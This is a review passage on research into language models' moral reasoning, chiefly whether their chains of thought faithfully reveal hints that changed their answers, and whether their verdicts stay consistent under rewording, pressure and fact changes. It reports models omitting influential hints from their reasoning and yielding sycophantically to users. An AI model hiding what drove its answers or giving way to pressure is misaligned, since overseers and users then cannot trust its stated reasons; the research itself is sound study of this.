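The most common test follows the logic of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on stockings and job applicants. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reasoning often leaves the hint out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

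In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Altogether, five kinds of written hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in these cases, under two scoring methods.

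| Hint | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Scored by keywords, then other models |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data include this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
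| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. Nearly all of the reasoning mentioned the professor's opinion, which is all the keyword search looks for. Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, and found that it did in only about half of the cases. Mentioning an influence is not the same as admitting that it decided the answer. Nora might tell her friend that she has never liked her colleague, but insist that this has nothing to do with the letter.

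As with dumbfounding, the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. It also varies between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on the stricter scoring. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous, and the model may have changed. Because the figures vary so much, we can't infer much from them about newer models.

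A few of the apparent failures may be answers that would have switched to the suggested option whatever the added sentence said, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. In those cases, the model had no influence to acknowledge. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which produced only 650 switches.

The final answer is much less informative than the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

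Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests of 15 leading models with ordinary questions. The models' answers were sometimes systematically biased, and their reasoning changed the facts between versions of a question in a way that supported the biased answer. Chance differences in which facts a model retrieves would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

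### Changing the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used tests of this kind to challenge the hint experiments. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may just be incomplete, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model's calculations. They gave hinted questions to three small models, and at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that didn't acknowledge it. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed for many combinations of model and hint, and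 in one case 60% did, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many answers to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in the question's data or formatting. They take the improvement as a sign that the stated reasoning is incomplete. But Ben normally reads only one answer, so a mention of the hint in another attempt won't help him.

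Planting a hint tests whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, while changing the chain of thought tests whether that reasoning influenced the answer. A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that an unmentioned hint can influence an answer partly by changing the reasoning.

Suppose Ben adds that Robert is his oldest friend. The model now writes at length about the sick child, says little about Anna's missed flight, and excuses Robert. Deleting the sentences about the child might well change the verdict, so these reasons helped to produce it. But the model selected them because of the friendship, which it never mentions. The liberal students did something similar when they chose a principle partly because of a victim's name and then applied it consistently.

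To find out where such an influence enters, researchers can restart a model from different points in its reasoning and compare the answers it reaches. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this method to distinguish a hint that causes one obviously bad step from one that slightly biases many steps. Someone checking a model's moral reasoning can spot one absurd step much more easily than a slight bias spread across many steps.

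### Who should the car save?

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons language models write before a moral decision with those they write after it. They wrote 640 versions of a story about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, and asked models to choose which of two people or groups to save. The versions differed in the people's age, gender, fitness and social status, and in the size of each group. Models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta either reasoned before deciding or decided before giving their reasons.

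Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were about outcomes, such as saving more lives or saving whoever will contribute more to society. The other eight were about duties and principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of duty-based reasons from the share of outcome-based ones. The average difference was 0.052 for reasons written before the decision and 0.230 for explanations written after it.

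These differences correspond to about 53% outcome-based reasons before the decision and 62% after it, so duty-based reasons were more common in chains of thought than in later explanations. Overall, slightly more than half of the reasons in chains of thought were still outcome-based, although Samway and colleagues say that chains of thought tend to favour duty-based reasons. Duty-based reasons clearly outnumbered outcome-based ones only in the stories that varied gender.

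The two sets of reasons may differ because the decisions differed, so they don't establish that models decide on one basis and explain themselves on another. The reasons came from separate runs. When one group was larger, models that reasoned first chose to save it about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for models that decided first.

It is still odd that models that decided first saved fewer people but gave more reasons based on outcomes. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models relied on associations with age or status and then constructed a justification. For example, a model might save one doctor rather than five criminals and then cite the doctor's future contribution. This could be rationalisation, but the model could also have chosen the doctor because of the expected contribution.

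The higher rate of saving the larger group is better evidence that written reasoning affects moral decisions, because the researchers controlled whether the reasoning came before the decision. They also found that models' decisions correlated more closely with reasons written beforehand than with explanations written afterwards. As they acknowledge, this doesn't establish causation. The correlation compares models with one another, and a model that often mentions the number of lives may also tend to save more lives without one causing the other.

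Researchers could test this more directly by keeping the story fixed and editing the chain of thought. If a model saves five people after writing that every life counts equally, they could replace that sentence with one about protecting the youngest and let the model continue. If it still saved the five just as often, the original sentence probably didn't produce the decision.

### Impressive reasons

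Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, scored models' justifications using Kohlberg's six stages. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the Heinz and trolley problems. The language models that did the scoring placed 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6, where people appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights. In the human figures Kasat and colleagues use for comparison, about 20% of responses reach those stages and about half are at stage 4.

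The models' choices were mostly consistent with their justifications, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage arguments for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way.

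The mismatches in this study are hard to interpret because Kohlberg scored justifications, not choices, so it is unclear what makes a choice "low-stage" on its own. A real mismatch would be strong evidence that the stated reason hadn't produced the choice. An example would be a model's argument that life matters more than property, followed by its verdict that Heinz mustn't steal the drug.

Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring may be circular. Developers train models to write the kind of moral reasoning that Kohlberg's highest stages describe, and the models that did the scoring had similar training. The scores are good evidence of how models write, but they can't show whether a principle guided a verdict.

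People's approval of a model's moral explanations can't show that the stated reasons produced its verdicts. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 501 American adults rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants, according to The Decoder. A second study compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. As the title indicates, the model rivalled him in *perceived* expertise.

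These ratings are relevant to whether a model's advice is worth reading. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports them alongside less favourable evaluations, including one that found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. But the raters saw only the finished explanation, so their ratings don't show whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. The Swedish participants also sounded convincing when they argued for the opposite of their original opinions.

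### Changing what happens inside the model

With models, researchers can also intervene on the internal activity that produces their verdicts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They started from moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

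They found a model's direction for loyalty, for example, by averaging its internal activity while it processed stories about loyalty and subtracting the average for other stories. They then checked whether this direction distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty. The directions for all five concerns did better than chance, though some only modestly. The directions already existed in models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be assistants.

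Yu and colleagues then changed the internal activity as a model answered a moral questionnaire. If h is the activity at some point and v is the direction for loyalty, they replaced h with h + αv, where α controls the strength of the change. A positive α made the model agree more with statements about loyalty, and a negative α made it agree less. Changing the activity had the expected effect in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

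So a change that doesn't appear in the text can shift a model's moral answers. This doesn't show what normally produces those answers, and Yu and colleagues didn't examine written reasons. The questionnaire covers the same concerns they used to find the directions, so the result is less surprising than a changed verdict about Robert would be.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) suggests that, in a dilemma, models internally represent the conflict between two moral concerns rather than a judgment that has already resolved it. If so, the verdict may form later, perhaps while the model writes its reasons. But the verdict could also already be present in internal activity that the paper's analysis didn't pick out.

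A much better experiment would combine Yu's method with the hint test. Researchers could push a model towards loyalty while it reasons about Anna and Robert. If the model then excused Robert and its reasoning included the idea that friends should stand by each other, the reasoning would reflect the push. If it excused him but its reasoning mentioned only fairness, the stated reason would differ from the one the researchers had induced. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment is the closest human equivalent, but they could induce only a feeling of disgust and had no record of what participants thought before answering.

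### Can a model be dumbfounded?

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gives GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 stories about harmless taboo violations. These stories are an interesting test because nobody has shown that language models feel disgust. But if a model condemned a family for eating their dead dog, that wouldn't show that people can condemn without emotion. The model learned from the writing of people who feel disgust, and it may reproduce their verdicts without whatever led people to them.

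Dumbfounding is hard to measure in a model. A person who runs out of reasons may fall silent or laugh, but a model can nearly always produce another sentence that looks like a reason. We would then count it as having a reason, even if its verdict didn't depend on that reason. We could also wrongly count a model as dumbfounded. Julie and Mark appear in many articles and lecture notes, so a model that generates "I can't explain it, it just seems wrong" may be repeating a famous answer. Researchers would need to use new stories and test whether the model's verdict stays the same when its reasons are removed.

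The comparison with human rationalisation is strongest for explanations that a model gives after its verdict. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves using theories common in their culture. Models learn from human writing, so they can draw on the same theories and give plausible explanations that, like people's, are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The comparison with human rationalisation is weakest on motives and beliefs. People who rationalise usually believe the reasons they give, and they often want to defend a view or look consistent. A model rewarded in training for persuasive explanations could produce the same kind of text without any such belief or wish. It is safer to say only that the stated reasons didn't produce the verdict, and to leave open whether the model was sincere.

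Giving an explanation also affects people and models differently afterwards. Participants in choice blindness experiments sometimes came to prefer the option they had been tricked into defending. A model's explanation can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, but it doesn't normally change the model, so it won't affect the answer the next person gets when they ask about Robert. Cushman's argument that people learn from their rationalisations therefore applies to a model only within a conversation, unless developers later use the text for training.

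Above all, a chain of thought is part of the process that leads to a model's answer, and researchers can rerun that process as often as they like. If the model's reasoning includes a sentence about the sick child, they can delete that sentence, leave everything else the same, and see what the model concludes. They can't restore Ben's first impression of Robert and have him judge again without thinking of the child.

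## Are language models' moral verdicts consistent and responsive to reasons?

Most people who ask a language model for moral advice can't edit its chain of thought and rerun it. But they can change the question and see what happens to the answer. Whatever goes on inside a person or a model, a reasoned judgment should have four marks:

- It changes when a morally relevant fact changes.
- It stays the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes.
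- It applies one principle in the same way to different cases.
- It gives way to a good argument, but not to mere pressure.

The four marks are evidence that a verdict depends on things that could justify it. They don't prove that anyone reasoned step by step, because a quick intuition could have all four. A single mark is weak evidence, because people can apply a principle consistently after choosing it for a bad reason, as some students did with Tyrone and Chip.

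### Julie and Mark with one fact changed

If a model condemns Julie and Mark on the principle that it is wrong to take a serious risk with an important relationship for fun, we can work out which changes to the story should change its verdict. The table compares this principle with a rule that sex between biological siblings is always wrong.

| Change to the story | Verdict under the relationship principle | Verdict under the flat rule |
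|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong |
| They were separated at birth, meet that evening and don't expect to meet again | Not wrong | Wrong |
| They are close friends, not siblings, and could easily ruin the friendship | Wrong | Not wrong |
| They know beforehand that nothing could damage their relationship | Not wrong | Wrong |
| The night does ruin their relationship | Wrong | Wrong |
| They use no contraception | Wrong | Wrong |
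| Their names are Priya and Tom | Wrong | Wrong |

If the model still condemns the siblings who were separated at birth but excuses the friends, its verdicts follow the flat rule rather than the principle it stated. If it condemns the siblings only when their relationship suffers, its verdicts depend on the outcome rather than the risk they took. If it excuses them under their original names but condemns them as Priya and Tom, neither principle explains its verdicts.

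A model's answers can vary between attempts, so researchers would have to present each version many times and compare how often its answers condemn the act. They should also use a new story with the same structure, since this one may be in the model's training data.

### When the facts change

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

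GPT-4o then generated up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family."

Each model answered each version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. Nearly all of the models chose to break the rule more often in the variations, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. For example, a model that agreed to kill the leader in 20% of its answers about strangers would typically agree in 25% to 35% of its answers to a variation. The strictest models shifted about as much as the most lenient ones, so a model that usually follows rules isn't necessarily harder to sway.

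In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgments shifted about as much as the models' did. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12 points) and least when the dilemma spelled out the consequences (8 points), while most of the models responded most strongly to consequences.

These shifts are weaker evidence of responsiveness to reasons than they may seem. Replacing strangers with relatives changes the facts, and many people think the change matters morally. But the other two variations mostly draw attention to what was already at stake, because Sauter and Schirmer kept the outcomes the same. Someone who had already taken the hostages' fear into account would have no reason to change her verdict on reading about "terrified screams."

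All the variations also favoured breaking the rule, and there were no versions with irrelevant sentences for comparison, so some of the shift might come from adding almost any text about the victims. A better test would include facts that count against breaking the rule, for example that the police are about to free the hostages.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more. Many of the 22 models have since been replaced, so current models may shift by different amounts. Sauter and Schirmer also strengthened or weakened the shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by changing its internal activity. Developers may therefore be able to control how much a model responds to context, but they would have to decide which context should matter.

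### When only the wording changes

The best-known evidence that wording affects models' moral verdicts comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models and 285 Americans. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no," even when rewording the question had reversed what "no" meant. People were somewhat sensitive to wording but had no general preference for "no."

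The biases appeared again in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit. They may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training didn't, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

All four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) are now old. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, with about 1.35 million questions on 20 dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act, and others whether it opposed the same act. Huang also changed the order of "yes" and "no," or replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B.

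Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest bias. When "yes" was listed before "no," the model almost always answered "no." It endorsed the act with the better consequences 91 percentage points less often when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no." Listing "no" first reduced this gap to about 49 points, and switching on extended reasoning also made it much smaller.

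GPT-5.6-Luna had a less obvious bias. With its reasoning switched off, it gave fairly consistent answers when Huang swapped "approve" and "oppose." But with neutral labels, it endorsed an act 42 points more often when endorsing it required an affirmative answer rather than a negative one. So the older models' preference for "no" isn't a general feature of language models, but Huang found some bias from the form of the question in every model. With so many comparisons, a few small biases would appear by chance, but gaps of 91 and 42 points are far too large for that.

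Huang's other results, however, suggest that the models have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which a forced yes or no can distort. When models could answer in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course of action. Two other models, from different companies, read these answers and agreed on the verdict 99.3% of the time. The verdicts also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same acts (median .87). The form of the question mattered most when a model was almost undecided and hardly at all when it clearly favoured one side. The dilemmas are well known, so the models' views may be less stable on unfamiliar ones.

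Researchers who overlook such effects can easily misjudge a model's values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

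### Doing something or letting it happen

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour the same outcome when the question changes what happens by default. In one of their 218 scenarios, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, he is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to kill it. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop him.

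A model's answers should be "yes" and then "no" if its verdict is that the deer should die, and "no" and then "yes" if its verdict is that the deer should live. The table shows how often four of the eight models gave one of these two pairs of answers.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
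| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |

Answering by coin toss would favour the same outcome in both versions half the time, so the results for Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o-mini are very poor. Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely answered "no" twice but often answered "yes" twice, which is just as inconsistent about the outcome. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family.

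Lee and colleagues chose hard cases. They had a language model answer each scenario from five philosophical perspectives, and kept only scenarios where at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the models they tested answered "no" twice in about 30% of these scenarios, compared with 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. These models are also small or old, so newer ones may be more consistent.

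Answering "no" twice can be consistent. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view might refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. To find out whether a model is applying such a principle, we would need to look at its reasons. If it refuses to order the killing because the deer's life matters, then refuses to stop it because the deer is suffering, it has changed principles between the two versions. If it says both times that we shouldn't intervene in nature, we can test that principle by asking about a deer caught in a fence, much as McHugh and colleagues tested people who condemned the siblings by asking them about boxing.

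Models can sound consistent without passing such a test. Kasat and colleagues found that each model's arguments stayed at nearly the same Kohlberg stage across six dilemmas, but arguments at the same stage can rest on different principles.

Lee and colleagues found that models gave more consistent answers when prompted to consider moral principles before saying yes or no. But fewer double "no" answers sometimes came with more double "yes" answers, so measuring consistency requires counting both.

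### Argument and pressure

Huang, like Sauter and Schirmer, asked each question in a fresh conversation, so no one challenged the models' verdicts. Real users often say when they disagree with an answer. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user's views sycophancy, and Lee and colleagues cite studies of it by Perez and colleagues (2023) and Sharma and colleagues (2024). Huang points out that a preference for answering yes is a different problem, because the questions contained no opinion for the model to agree with.

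Sycophancy may also change from one generation of models to the next. Huang cites Parikh's 2026 study of 45 models, which reports such a trend, so results from older models may not hold for newer ones.

Measuring how often a model changes its verdict when a user objects isn't enough to show whether it responds to reasons, because a model that never changed its verdict would resist all pressure but also ignore every good argument. Suppose Ben describes something Robert did, and a model says Robert did nothing wrong because his daughter was ill. If Ben replies "I disagree," or "I teach ethics, and I disagree," he gives the model no reason to change its verdict, except that his expertise might count for a little. If he points out that, in the story he told, Robert's wife was at home with the child all morning, he gives it a good argument, because this undermines the excuse the model relied on.

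Researchers could compare how often a good argument and bare disagreement change the model's verdict. If the argument changed it in 60% of conversations and bare disagreement in 50%, the argument would have added only ten percentage points. They would also need cases in which the model's first verdict was wrong and the user pushed for a better one. Otherwise, a model that always gave in could appear to be correcting its mistakes.

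Ben shouldn't be much reassured when a model agrees with him after he has argued with it, unless it has passed a test like this on moral questions. It may have agreed because his argument was good or because he insisted.

### Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

Another approach is to judge a model's moral analysis directly, as Chiu and colleagues did in 2025 with MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, call it a test of "procedural and pluralistic" reasoning, meaning that it evaluates how a model reasons and allows for different moral outlooks. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, such as identifying everyone the decision would affect. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

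The 13 models' scores in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* average 70.9 out of 100. The paper argues that these scores make models look worse than they are, because an open-ended answer doesn't have to mention everything its author considers relevant. When three leading models wrote criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had, their criteria covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers' did. Their ordinary answers had scored between 68.2 and 71.9.

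The paper also argues that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, contrary to MoReBench's instructions. Rewriting 44% of them to be more general raised the average score to 89.3.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes a score of 70 as proof of bad moral reasoning. The paper acknowledges that no human analyses were scored in the same way, so we don't know whether a good philosopher would do better than 70. But the higher scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models tested. More general criteria are also easier to meet, and after the rewriting even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0.

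The results for writing criteria raise a similar doubt. Mistral 7B, another small model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests the task mostly measures whether a model can list the usual considerations, which even a small model can do. The philosophers left out more than twice as many of the models' points as the models left out of theirs. But a large share of the points the philosophers left out concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, which aren't clearly moral considerations.

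The evidence therefore supports the paper's claim that models can identify morally relevant considerations, but we can infer less from it about how well they weigh them. A model could list both the patient's autonomy and his wish for a happy holiday, then reach a verdict that depends on neither. The paper says its results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

### Why matching human verdicts is not enough

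Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, the philosopher who defends ordinary moral thinking against debunking arguments, is a co-author.

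UAB, May's university in Alabama, gives the example of using a model to decide who receives an organ transplant. Suppose a model's verdicts match those of a hospital's doctors in 95 out of 100 past cases. Its verdicts may depend on how urgently each patient needed the organ and how much they would benefit, or on something that usually goes along with these, such as the length of the medical notes. The difference would show only in unusual cases, such as a patient who has long notes but doesn't need the organ.

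Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial evaluations, designed to find ways to make a model fail, and confirmatory ones, designed to find positive evidence of competence. In the transplant case, researchers might run an adversarial test by lengthening the notes or adding a touching but irrelevant story about a patient. For a confirmatory test, they might change how much the patient would benefit and check that the model's ranking changed accordingly.

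Sauter and Schirmer's comparison with people suggests that a model can share people's verdicts without responding to the same things. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey's participants on 65% of the unaltered dilemmas, but the sizes of its shifts when the dilemmas were varied correlated only modestly with theirs (between .28 and .50). An older model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts matched people's better for two of the three kinds of variation. These correlations are imprecise because they come from at most 20 dilemmas.

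Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The order of two stories can affect philosophers' verdicts, and a victim's name can affect students' verdicts, so a model that matched people perfectly would share these faults. People also disagree with each other, which Haas and colleagues treat as a separate problem for systems used around the world. On some questions, we should expect a competent model to recognise several reasonable answers rather than match the most popular one.

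*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, makes a similar criticism of tests that mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), also objects to the focus on predicting verdicts. In a prepared scenario, someone has already selected the relevant facts, but when Ben describes a quarrel in his own words, the model also has to notice what he left out.

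### Which uses the evidence supports

Models are useful for finding considerations a person may have missed. A doctor who is unsure whether to tell a patient about an uncertain test result could ask a model for the strongest reasons on each side. She can judge those reasons herself, so it matters little whether the model's own verdict would be based on them.

She can also ask the model for a verdict as a second opinion, if she tests it. She should let the model answer in its own words, ask again with the question reversed, and change the supposedly decisive fact. If the verdict stays the same when the question is reversed but changes with the fact, it deserves some consideration. If reversing the question changes the verdict, the model probably had no clear view, and she should rely on the reasons instead.

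The evidence doesn't support letting a single yes or no from a model settle a contested case, such as a transplant decision or an appeal against a school expulsion. An organisation that wants to use a model for such cases would need to test the exact version it plans to use on the kinds of cases it handles, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

The evidence also does not support using models in place of human participants in experiments on moral judgment, as some researchers have proposed. Such experiments usually measure how verdicts change when the researcher alters the story or the question, and models and people can differ in how their verdicts change even when they agree about the original case.
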